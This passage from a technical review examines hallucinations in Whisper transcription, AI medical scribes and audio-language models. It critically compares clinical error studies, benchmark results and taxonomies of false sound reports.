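A second approach sorts errors by what they would lead a reader to wrongly believe. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, collected 298 patient utterances that commercial recognisers had transcribed with errors. Some came from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and the rest from mock consultations with family doctors. Two clinicians compared the correct and faulty versions of each utterance in context. They judged whether someone who read only the faulty version would understand the patient's condition differently, and whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant.

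This scale covers every form of error, including a missing or added "not", and lets a clinician dismiss an invented phrase that makes no difference.

The two clinicians gave the same rating in 79% of cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54). Most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. After settling these differences, they rated most of the errors as having no impact. The sample can't show how often dangerous errors occur, because the team left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added some very poor ones.

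WER and automatic measures of similarity in meaning matched the clinicians' ratings poorly. A language model with instructions tuned for the task agreed with the clinicians' final rating in 90% of 50 test cases. The severity labels in *HALAS* have less support, because a language model assigned them without any comparison with human ratings. But 50 cases is a small test, and several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company that runs the cataract calls.

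### Unequal rates between speakers

Koenecke and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group (p = 0.019). The gap remained when they compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education.

They suspected that pauses were responsible, since Whisper tends to write text when nobody is speaking. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, however, the segments with and without hallucinations were much more alike:

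| Speakers | Non-vocal share, with hallucination | Non-vocal share, without hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| With aphasia | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control group | 16.2% | 15.4% |

The team then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a hallucination change with each factor while the others stay fixed. Its main terms were:

log(odds) = constant + 0.951 × non-vocal share + 0.056 × number of words + 0.368 × aphasia + other terms

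The non-vocal share runs from 0 to 1, and aphasia is coded as 1 for speakers who have it and 0 for others. The other terms include age, education and hearing. Both the non-vocal share and the number of words had statistically significant effects, so the regression supports a link between pauses and hallucinations.

With the group averages, the extra non-vocal time raises the odds of hallucination for speakers with aphasia by about 28%, but their fewer words per segment, 12 against 16, lower the odds by about 20%. These two effects nearly cancel out, which leaves most of the gap between the groups to the aphasia term. That term raises the odds by about 44% but falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The regression therefore does not show that pauses explain the gap.

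In another comparison, the team matched 2,352 segments on speaking speed and non-vocal share as well as on the speakers' characteristics, and the gap widened. The paper prints the rates as "0.02% versus 0.006%", but 0.02% of 2,352 segments is less than one segment, so these must be proportions, equal to about 2% and 0.6%. Something else about aphasic speech, such as broken-off words or unusual sentences, may therefore matter too.

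A regression on existing recordings also cannot prove that pauses cause hallucinations. Experiments that added silence or noise to the same speech provide better evidence for that. The segments came from only 437 people, and the paper does not describe adjusting for repeated segments from one speaker, so the results may be less certain than the p-values indicate.

Transcripts can also omit what these speakers say. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), a study of Dutch speakers, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for controls. The worst transcripts contained long hallucinations or lacked whole passages that Whisper had wrongly treated as silence. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper wrote nothing when people with dementia spoke quietly and hallucinated when it couldn't recognise their speech.

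Accent can make a larger difference than aphasia did. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 inserted words equal to 9.62% of the reference words for Indian-accented speech, but only 0.96% for US speech. The smaller Whisper medium had a rate of 1.53% on the same Indian-accented recordings, so a larger model does not necessarily perform more equally across speakers. Much of the inserted text in this collection consisted of loops, which make a transcript hard to use but are less likely than a plausible false sentence to mislead a reader.

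### Rival services and the December retest

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 problem segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The result shows that a recogniser could process this audio without inventing text. But the team had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, so the comparison could not detect hallucinations that the other services produced elsewhere. *HALAS* later found invented words in transcripts from several recognisers unrelated to Whisper.

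The other services still transcribed speakers with aphasia less accurately. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared services from the same five companies and OpenAI, using transcripts from October 2023. WER was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia on all six services. Long pauses, which led Whisper to add text, caused Microsoft's default model to stop transcribing and leave text out, so the team had to use a different version.

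In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues transcribed the 187 segments again. Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of them, nine from speakers with aphasia. Its output varied between runs, so some hallucinations would have disappeared without the update. But the 187 segments had produced invented text 83% of the time in the first two runs, and a fall to 6% is far too large to be chance. In a separate sample of 250 segments, one had a hallucination that had not appeared in either earlier run.

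This was a real improvement in one online service, but it is little evidence about the downloadable versions of Whisper, which people run with their own settings. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that two runs of Whisper generally gave different hallucinations even with the same settings.

### Reports from people who use Whisper

In October 2024, the Associated Press published an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen engineers and researchers. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, give three much higher rates:

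- A researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected.
- An engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts.
- A developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

These recollections are weak evidence of how often Whisper fails in general. They come from people who had noticed a problem, and the article doesn't report how they defined a hallucination or which settings they used.

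They may still be consistent with the 1% in *Careless Whisper*, because that rate applies to segments averaging ten seconds. An hour of audio contains 360 such segments. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing a hallucination, 97% of hour-long transcripts would contain at least one. Real errors cluster in difficult recordings, so the actual share would be lower, but a small rate per segment can still affect most long transcripts.

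The investigation is not fully independent of the academic study either. Schellmann co-wrote both, and the Pulitzer Center supported both.

The article is most useful as evidence of where people were using Whisper. OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains", but more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a medical tool that the company Nabla had built on it. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The article also reports that Whisper invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics", though it doesn't link this to Nabla's tool or to any patient.

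There is much less evidence of harm from legal use. Koenecke and colleagues discuss court proceedings, prison phone calls and automated job interviews, and argue that biased transcripts in hiring could violate US disability law. These concerns are reasonable, but neither they nor the Associated Press identify a case in which invented text affected a legal decision.

### Medical scribes and their two stages

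An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Many scribes first transcribe the conversation and then use a language model to turn the transcript into a note. *For the record*, a review of these tools, explains that the two steps have different aims. Writing a note requires a judgement about what to leave out, and omitting small talk is good practice, but the same omission would be an error in a verbatim transcript, which should contain what people said.

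The transcription and note-writing stages can each add errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic whose scribe turned the drug name pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, which is clearly a mishearing. After another patient had talked about their cancer history, the note contained "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which looks like an addition from the note-writing stage. One stage can also compound the other's error. The drug name nebivolol became the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", apparently because it was misheard and then written up as a clinical finding.

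A transcript and the note generated from it can differ in quality. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated them separately for six products. Two products had "good" transcripts but "excellent" notes, and one had the reverse. A language model may correct small transcription errors from context, but it may also make a serious one look more credible. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* lists the relation between recognition errors and note errors as a question for further research.

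#### Errors that arise in the note

Researchers can study note-writing separately from transcription by giving a language model a transcript and comparing its note with that transcript. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences of such notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations, and that 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, which makes a medical scribe, so the test was not independent.

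*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit. In the summer of 2026, the team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings or transcripts from existing research collections, some with actors as patients, and the team wrote 40 themselves. They used one language model to search the notes for possible errors. That model and a second one then tried to refute each important error, and a third settled their disagreements.

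At least one error remained in 177 notes (31.3%). These errors included 207 wrong statements, 181 additions and 143 omissions, though the team sometimes counted the same error more than once. The table combines some of the team's examples with those from the Dutch clinic. The last column is inferred from the kind of error.

| In the consultation | In the record | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|
| The drug pantoprazole | "Plant care", in Dutch | Transcription |
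| Cetraben, a skin cream | Cetirizine, an antihistamine | Probably transcription |
| An inaudible answer about allergies | A definite aspirin allergy | Either |
| A heart test still to be arranged | A heart test done that day | Note-writing |
| A telephone call with no examination | Findings from a physical examination | Note-writing |
| A history of cancer | Advice to continue chemotherapy | Note-writing |

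The invented aspirin allergy shows why errors need to be classified separately by form and by harm. It is the kind of short, plausible addition a recogniser might make over any unclear passage, but the patient had chest pain, so the false entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

The stages can be separated cleanly for only one of the three products, Scribe A. It received the written transcript, so its errors arose in writing the note, and 21.3% of its notes had at least one. A common error was leaving out a diagnosis the doctor had stated. Scribes B and C received audio, and 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes had errors. The products also write notes differently, so the gap between these rates and Scribe A's does not measure transcription errors.

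The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly the reviewing models judged. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of possible errors that one model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard they used, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as having an error.

Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33. They also saw 13 of the rejected errors and judged all of them genuine. The strict count may therefore be too low, although clinicians may also tend to agree that something is an error when someone presents it as one.

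The scribes also had no patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Doctors' notes also contain unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by an AI scribe vendor in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. A fair estimate of the harm from AI scribes would need to compare them with doctors in this way.

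#### Errors in live use

Evidence from real clinics is less systematic. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians in one medical group reported that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent, but they were checking their own notes, so the count excludes any errors they missed.

In August 2026, Healthwatch England, which represents patients in the National Health Service (NHS), warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use and that the UK regulated none of them as a medical device. The Chinese-language news report *英國NHS警告：AI醫療記錄系統出錯，誤記藥物與診斷恐危及病人安全* (星島日報, 2026) describes a case in which "no demyelination" (no loss of the protective coating around nerves) became serious nerve damage in the record, and the patient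 panicked. The report does not establish at which stage the error occurred.

This is direct evidence of harm to a patient, but it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) adds that patients often found the errors themselves. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't protect patients who never read their records or can't recognise a wrong diagnosis.

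### When the recording no longer exists

Burke and Schellmann report that Nabla's tool deleted the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". Deleting it protects patients if someone later gains access to the system, but removes the evidence needed to check a transcript.

If the transcript has been kept, a reviewer can compare the note with it and find errors introduced when the note was written. This comparison would not reveal errors made by the speech recogniser. For example, if Whisper adds "I'm allergic to aspirin" during a pause and the language model copies the allergy into the note, the note will match the transcript even though the patient never mentioned the allergy.

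Deleting the audio also rules out the simplest automatic checks, such as running the recogniser again to see whether a suspicious sentence changes, as Koenecke and colleagues did, or comparing its transcript with another recogniser's. The remaining detectors use only the text, and they perform poorly.

The doctor can still correct the note from memory, and Nabla required doctors to review and approve each one. This works best right after the visit and for statements the doctor would remember. If a patient disputes an entry months later, neither of them can prove what was said. Keeping the audio until the doctor has approved the note would let the doctor check the note against it when that is most useful, with less risk to privacy than keeping it longer, but it would not settle later disputes.

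Without recordings, outsiders also cannot measure how often a tool invents text in practice. Nabla reported that doctors had used its tool in 7 million visits, but calculating an error rate would require audio from a sample of those visits.

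## Kinds of false claims about what a recording contains

An LALM can describe a recording in its own words or answer questions about it, so it can make kinds of mistakes that a speech recogniser can't. A transcript contains only the spoken words, in order, while a description may also state which sounds occur, what produces them, what they are like, and when and how often they occur. Any of these statements can be false. Soi and colleagues call such errors context hallucinations.

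### Six basic errors

A model that describes sounds can go wrong in six basic ways:

- It reports an absent sound. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AHA*, give the example of a door that never opens.
- It leaves out a sound that is present, such as a faint hiss before a loud impact.
- It detects a real sound but names the wrong source, such as a whip for a cap gun.
- It gives a real sound the wrong attribute, for instance by describing a train that is moving away as approaching.
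- It puts sounds in the wrong order, for instance by placing a gunshot after someone speaks when the shot came first.
- It gets a count or a duration wrong. When a bell rang twice in a recording, the LALM Qwen2-Audio answered that it rang six times.

The first three errors overlap. A model that reports a whip when the recording contains a cap gun has both added a sound that isn't there and missed one that is. Chen and colleagues put invented and mislabelled sounds in a single category because both are failures to match sounds to the right names.

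A model that fails to mention a sound adds nothing unsupported, just as when it leaves a word out of a transcript. The omission becomes a false claim only if the model says the sound is absent, for example by answering "no" when asked "Is there a hiss?"

### Paired recordings for presence, order and source

In *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) wrote yes-or-no questions about three of these errors: 10,800 on whether a sound exists, 3,116 on order and 1,614 on what they call attributes. They asked the same question about both recordings in a pair.

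For the existence test, they laid several sounds, such as a barking dog and a cough, over a background recording. They then made a second version without one of the sounds and asked about that sound. For the order test, both recordings contained the same two sounds in opposite orders. For the attribute test, an infant cried while a woman laughed in one recording, and the woman cried while the infant laughed in the other. "Attribute" here means which source makes which sound, not a property such as loudness.

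The pairs expose a model that always answers "yes", because it gets about half of all questions right but never both questions in a pair. The table gives results for some of the ten systems.

| System | Existence: answered "yes" | Existence: both right | Order: answered "yes" | Order: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 92.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| SALMONN-13B | 86.0% | 7.3% | 81.8% | 12.6% |
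| GAMA | 67.5% | 10.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.0% | 2.2% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| Captioner plus text model | 12.5% | 16.3% | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Random guessing would get both answers right in 25% of pairs, but none of the ten systems reached 20% on either test. Qwen2-Audio's overall accuracy on existence was 54.4% because it answered "yes" almost regardless of the recording. In 95.4% of the pairs, it correctly reported the sound when it was present and still reported it after Kuan and Lee had removed it.

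Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite problem and denied most of the sounds present. It also gave no usable "yes" or "no" to about a third of the order questions. In the last system in the table, one model writes a caption and a text-only language model answers from it. This system probably answered "no" so often because captions rarely list every sound.

All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform. The pairing is still useful because it distinguishes a model that detects a change in the audio from one that gives the same answer every time.

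### Sorting by origin, form and cause

Kuan and Lee sorted errors by the question that reveals them. Later teams chose other principles, and their categories do not line up.

*AHa-Bench* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into three types by their source. Semantic hallucinations concern the meaning of spoken words, acoustic hallucinations concern the sounds themselves, and semantic-acoustic confusion mixes the two. For example, a speaker mentions a cat, and the model answers that a cat is meowing. In another case, what a speaker says about their own age or sex contradicts the sound of their voice.

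Some of the benchmark's questions on meaning test language comprehension more than hallucination. One asks whether a sentence mentions "peace" when the speaker said "piece". Another asks the model to transcribe a recording of someone saying "Please name your favorite book". Qwen2-Audio replied with a list of popular books, which did not follow the instruction but made no false claim about the recording.

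Cheng and colleagues tested seven open models and found that they had particular trouble understanding words and sounds together. A later and much larger test, reported in *One Waveform, Two Stories* (Wang, Li and Yoshino, 2026), supports this. The paper gives the size of AHa-Bench as 396 clips and 906 questions. Wang, Li and Yoshino combined recordings of everyday sounds with a synthetic voice that described them truly or falsely. A clip of a barking dog, for example, might come with a voice talking about barking or about a siren. They then asked five open models which sound was present. Accuracy was 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points lower when the voice contradicted the sound than when it agreed.

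Part of that gap arises because a true statement gives away the answer, even to a model that ignores the barking. The models were highly accurate on many of the same sounds without speech, which is better evidence that the false statements misled them. In a related test on order, the models still made many errors when the voice spoke only after all the other sounds had ended, so the speech did more than drown out the sounds.

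#### Errors in time

Chen and colleagues sort errors by their form, with an emphasis on time. They distinguish four types:

- Event omission means that the model fails to mention a sound that a listener can perceive.
- False event identity covers both invented sounds and real sounds with the wrong name.
- Temporal relation error means that the model reverses the order of events or misstates which one caused another.
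- Quantitative temporal error covers wrong counts and wrong comparisons of duration.

Their test, AHA-Eval, uses clips with several sounds and asks which one comes first, how often one occurs or which lasts longest. Ten volunteers checked the reference answers. (A different team has used the same name, AHA-Eval, for a test that combines misleading questions with speech about absent events.)

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
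|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 77.8% | 74.7% | 84.7% | 61.4% | 70.6% |
| False identity | 72.2% | 80.8% | 57.6% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Order or cause | 34.1% | 34.8% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 30.5% |
| Count or duration | 63.6% | 58.3% | 72.5% | 75.3% | 69.6% |

These are error rates, and they don't add up to 100% because each type has its own set of questions. Chen and colleagues can assign several types to one question, so one wrong answer may raise several rates. The lower rates for order don't show that order is easier, since some of those questions probably need only a "yes" or "no", which a model can guess.

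#### Errors in free descriptions

Huang, Zaman and Unoki (2026), in *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs*, studied captions, whose content is left to the model. They started with about 5,000 clips, each described by five people, discarded those with widely differing descriptions, and built a set of 1,000 from the rest. For each clip in the set, they wrote a corrected reference caption, removing anything people had inferred rather than heard and adding quiet sounds the original captions had missed.

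They also have four types, but only some of them match those of Chen and colleagues:

- An acoustic attribute hallucination gives a real sound a property or action that the audio does not support.
- A source or material hallucination names the wrong object or substance as the origin of a real sound.
- A fabricated event is a sound with no basis in the audio at all.
- A prior-driven hallucination is content that comes mainly from language habits or common sense instead of the recording.

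A language model compared each caption with the reference and assigned the types. Across 13 models, the hallucination rate (the share of captions with at least one hallucination) ranged from 19.42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 40.50% for SALMONN-7B. The most common type was a wrong source or material, though it tied with wrong attributes for GPT-audio.

The judge had only the caption and the reference, so it could count a real sound as a hallucination if the reference didn't mention it. Correcting the references by hand makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because no short caption describes everything in a busy recording.

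#### Errors by task

In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a claim that the acoustic evidence does not support, and they name three kinds. Fabrication is claiming that a sound is present when it is not. Evidence contradiction is making a claim that conflicts with a definite fact about the audio, such as the order of two sounds. Unjustified affirmative bias is answering "yes" without enough evidence.

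The paper also sorts its questions into three dimensions. Temporal comparison covers order, overlap, counts, speed and loudness. Recognition covers the presence and attributes of sounds. Consistency covers answers that become contradictory or unsupported when the researchers alter the input, for example by swapping words in a transcription and asking whether it still matches the recording. The paper calls this last kind "semantic", but it has little in common with the semantic hallucinations in AHa-Bench, which concern the meaning of speech.

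### One clip under five schemes

In a hypothetical recording, a man says "I'll feed the cat", a dog close to the microphone barks three times, and then a car horn sounds once. The table applies each scheme to five false descriptions of this clip. The description in the last row is true but leaves out the horn.

| Description | Kuan and Lee | Cheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
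|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat meows | Existence | Semantic-acoustic confusion | False identity | Fabricated event, prior-driven or both | Recognition or consistency; fabrication |
| A trumpet plays after the barking | Attribute or existence | Acoustic | False identity | Source or material | Recognition; fabrication or contradiction |
| The dog is far away | None | Acoustic | None | Acoustic attribute | Recognition; contradiction |
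| The horn sounds before the dog barks | Order | Acoustic | Temporal relation | None | Temporal comparison; contradiction |
| The dog barks five times | None | Acoustic | Quantitative temporal | None, or acoustic attribute | Temporal comparison; contradiction |
| A man speaks and a dog barks | Existence, if the model denies the horn | Acoustic, if the model denies the horn | Event omission | Not a hallucination | Recognition, if the model denies the horn |

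AHa-Bench's scheme is most informative about the cat, because it connects the false claim to the speaker's words. It puts the next four descriptions in one category, although a developer would want to treat a miscounted bark and an imaginary trumpet differently. The four types from Chen and colleagues separate the timing errors, but none of them covers the distant dog. Huang and colleagues' scheme can classify the distant dog but has no clear category for the reversed order.

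False claims about a sound's presence and its source are hard to tell apart. If a model reports a trumpet in a recording of a horn, it may have detected the horn and named it wrongly, or missed the horn and invented a trumpet. The description is the same in both cases. Timing can help, because a trumpet reported exactly when the horn sounds is more likely to be a misnamed horn. A misheard word in a transcript similarly takes the place of a real one. But short captions often give no times.

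A single false answer can also fit two of the three cases from Zhao and colleagues. If a model answers "yes" to "Is there a cat meowing?" when the recording has no meowing, the answer is a fabrication, and it may also come from affirmative bias. Deciding whether it does requires looking at many answers, because affirmative bias is a tendency to say "yes" too often.

#### Where omission counts

Only Chen and colleagues classify omission as a separate type of hallucination. They argue that it makes the model's description of the scene less complete, and that it often happens because the model focuses on loud sounds. Huang and colleagues object that yes-or-no tests tend to count missed sounds as hallucinations.

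The objection holds for descriptions, because nobody expects a caption to list everything, and "A man speaks and a dog barks" can be true even if it leaves out other sounds. It is weaker for direct questions, because a model that answers "no, there is no car horn" makes a false claim if the recording contains one. Counting omissions as hallucinations also changes the totals a lot. In the AHA-Eval results, Kimi-Audio had the highest omission rate of the five models and the lowest rate of false identity, so it would look much less reliable in a ranking that included omissions than in one that counted only invented or misnamed sounds.

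#### Where cause and form mix

Three of the four types from Huang and colleagues describe what is wrong with the caption, while the fourth, prior-driven hallucination, describes why the model wrote it. The meowing cat could belong to two types because it is a fabricated event whose cause could be a learned association between mentions of a cat and cat noises.

The types often occur together in the same caption. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 26.53% of captions contained a hallucination, but the published rates for the four types add up to 43.52%, so each affected caption had about 1.6 types on average. This figure does not measure how often a single claim received two labels, because some captions contain several separate errors.

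The judge also can't determine the cause of an error by comparing two texts. If a caption of a park recording mentions birdsong and the reference does not, the captioning model may have guessed birdsong because it is plausible in a park, or it may have mistaken a squeaky wheel for a bird. The prior-driven rates, from 2.31% to 14.97%, are better read as the share of captions with errors that look like guesses from context. Establishing the cause takes experiments that change the audio or the question while keeping everything else the same.

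### HalluAudio's results by domain

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark that covers speech, environmental sound and music. They filled question templates with labels from existing collections, and three researchers checked the results, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91). They report a total of 5,720 questions, although their counts for the separate tasks add up to 5,917. They designed 621 of the questions to be about something absent from the recording, such as what a woman says when no woman speaks.

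The team tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier, though not every model in every domain. The table gives the average accuracy for nine of them. The last two columns show how often each model answered correctly about environmental sounds that were present and about random sounds that were absent.

| Model | Speech | Environmental sound | Music | Correct on present sounds | Correct on absent sounds |
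|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | – | 84.7% | 51.0% | 88.0% | 98.2% |
| MiMo-Audio | 52.8% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 95.3% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 38.3% | 72.6% | 58.1% | 99.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 45.5% | 71.0% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.7% | 67.4% | 27.6% | 97.6% | 11.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | – | 64.8% | 58.1% | 27.0% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.6% | 39.4% | 31.5% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
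| Kimi-Audio | 40.7% | 38.8% | 45.4% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Pengi | 16.7% | 24.7% | 28.4% | 34.3% | 46.1% |

MiMo-Audio did best on speech and music, and came close to Qwen2.5-Omni on environmental sound. The seven models tested in all three domains averaged 34% accuracy on speech, 57% on environmental sound and 46% on music.

#### Speech

Speech looks hardest partly because two of its ten tasks use questions about words that nobody spoke. In one, the recording contains only noise and the question is "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Ten of the eleven models tested on speech were right less than 9% of the time. MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" to one such clip and Phi-4 answered "and subscribe for more videos!" These answers are much like the stock phrases that Whisper outputs when transcribing silence. GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs.

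The exception was Llama-Omni2, which scored 99.93%. But when given the same clip, it replied that it had no access to the recording. The scoring may have counted such refusals as correct, in which case the high score does not show that the model recognised the noise.

Excluding the two tasks about absent speech raises the seven models' mean accuracy on speech from 34% to 40%, still the lowest of the three domains. Some models also failed to detect altered transcriptions. When the team deleted words from a transcription and asked whether it matched the recording, Step-Audio-2 was right only 2.53% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% if half the answers were "yes". A score this low suggests that the model judged nearly every altered text to match.

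#### Environmental sound and music

For environmental sound, many models had the most trouble with questions about several sounds at once or about absent sounds. Audio Flamingo 3 correctly answered 98.7% of questions about the order of sounds, but only 13.3% of questions about whether a clip contained more than one kind of sound. An average score hides such differences, so a developer could learn little from it about whether a model can identify which of two sounds came first.

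Most models did poorly on counting questions about music. Zhao and colleagues asked models how many types of sound occurred in recordings of the mridangam, a South Indian drum. MiMo-Audio answered 69% and 67% of the questions correctly in the two sets, while GPT-4o-Audio answered 21% and 15% correctly. High-level questions were easier. For example, GPT-4o-Audio distinguished speech from music 99.2% of the time.

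Some of the music results look more like fixed answers than judgements. When asked whether the first or the second sound was louder, four models scored exactly 100% and Step-Audio-2 scored 0%. If the louder sound came first in half the clips, a model that couldn't compare the sounds would be right about half the time. A score of 0% without any refusals would mean either that the model detected the difference and always reversed it, or that the correct answer was nearly always the same. The second explanation is more plausible, and it would also make the perfect scores less impressive.

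The wording of the questions does not seem to explain the models' failures. When Zhao and colleagues rephrased 1,000 questions by hand, the scores of five models changed by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. This check does not show whether the balance of right answers affected the scores.

### Yes answers and refusals

Zhao and colleagues measure the tendency to answer "yes" with a simple ratio:

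yes ratio = "yes" answers / all yes-or-no questions

A high ratio is a sign of bias only if "yes" is not usually the right answer. The last two columns of the table are a better test for bias. Kimi-Audio was right about 93.6% of the sounds that were present and 6.4% of those that were absent. If its wrong answers about absent sounds were all "yes", it said "yes" equally often whether or not the sound was in the recording. Qwen2-Audio was only slightly more selective, while Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio rejected nearly all the absent sounds and still recognised most of those present.

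The paper lists Qwen2.5-Omni among the models that answered "yes" too often across speech and environmental sound, but its results don't support this. The speech results don't include Qwen2.5-Omni, and the model wrongly said that absent environmental sounds were present at most 1.8% of the time. It may have been biased on other questions, such as those about order.

The paper reports that Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio both answered "yes" to almost every question about musical order, yet GPT-4o-Audio was right on 99.66% of them and Qwen2.5-Omni on 49.38%. Those scores are possible only if "yes" was correct nearly every time for GPT-4o-Audio and about half the time for Qwen2.5-Omni, so at least one of the reported results must be wrong or describe a different set of questions.

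A model can also fail by declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues define the false refusal rate as:

false refusal rate = refusals / questions that have a valid answer

Gemini 2.5 Flash refused often in all three domains. Qwen2-Audio refused mainly on particular tasks, such as counting words or comparing the speed and loudness of speech. MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-2, Kimi-Audio and Phi-4 hardly ever refused on speech.

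Refusals explain some of the lowest accuracies. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-Audio both scored 0% on the loudness of speech, even though the question has only two possible answers. When the team asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two voices overlapped, it replied that it had no access to external audio files. But the same model can process audio. When Huang and colleagues had it describe environmental sounds, its hallucination rate was 26.85%, close to that of several other models. Its last place on speech in HalluAudio is therefore probably due more to how it responded to the test than to how well it can interpret sound.

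Zhao and colleagues call false refusal a distinct form of hallucination, but this conflicts with their own definition, because a plain refusal makes no claim about the sounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reply did include a false statement, but it was about the model's access to the file, not the voices. A refusal is still a failure when the answer is audible. A model that refused every question would never invent a sound, but it would be useless. Reporting refusals separately avoids giving such a model a good score, and also avoids counting its refusals as hallucinations.

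Measured error rates can depend as much on the test as on the model. In HalluAudio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrongly identified at most 1.8% of randomly chosen absent sounds as present. Huang and colleagues found fabricated events in 10.25% of its captions, and its error rate for false identity in AHA-Eval was 70.6%. Rejecting a random sound is easy because it is often implausible in the scene. Captioning gives the model more room to add something plausible. AHA-Eval tests exact details of clips with several sounds, so a wrong answer there may be an ordinary mistake about a difficult recording.

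## Why models report sounds that are not there

An LALM may report an absent sound because the sound would fit the scene, or because the wording of the question implies that it is present. If the model also takes in video, the images can lead it to report an absent sound too. These causes often act together, so researchers change one input at a time and measure how the answers change.

### Typical scenes suggest typical sounds

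A language prior often leads to the right answer, because most recordings of farms or streets contain the usual sounds. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) replaced the recordings in a multiple-choice test with 30 seconds of silence. The models still chose the right answer 49.8% of the time on average, compared with 25.5% for random guessing. They did best on questions about sounds (54.8%) and worst on questions about speech (42.7%).

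The same expectations mislead a model when the recording is unusual. Luo and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the text contradicts the audio. The models' accuracy dropped sharply on it, but they remained confident.

In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of plausibility on six models. Their benchmark, AHA-Eval, is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' test of the same name. Its questions are about absent sounds that are either plausible for the scene, such as a dog barking outdoors, or implausible, such as beeping in a nature recording.

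A model that relied only on acoustic evidence should reject plausible and implausible absent sounds about equally often. If it accepts more of the plausible ones, expectations about which sounds are likely are probably contributing. Accepting implausible sounds needs another explanation, such as a failure to use the recording or a bias toward answering "yes".

The team also varied the wording of the questions. A direct question asks whether the sound is present, while a presupposing question assumes it is, for example "How many times does a cow moo in the recording?" The table shows how often each model accepted the absent sound. A language model judged the answers and agreed with people on about 92% of a sample of 200.

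| Model | Direct, implausible | Direct, plausible | Presupposing, implausible | Presupposing, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9% | 15.6% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6% | 21.4% | 76.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6% | 28.3% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 24.4% | 64.3% | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| R1-AQA | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 77.6% |

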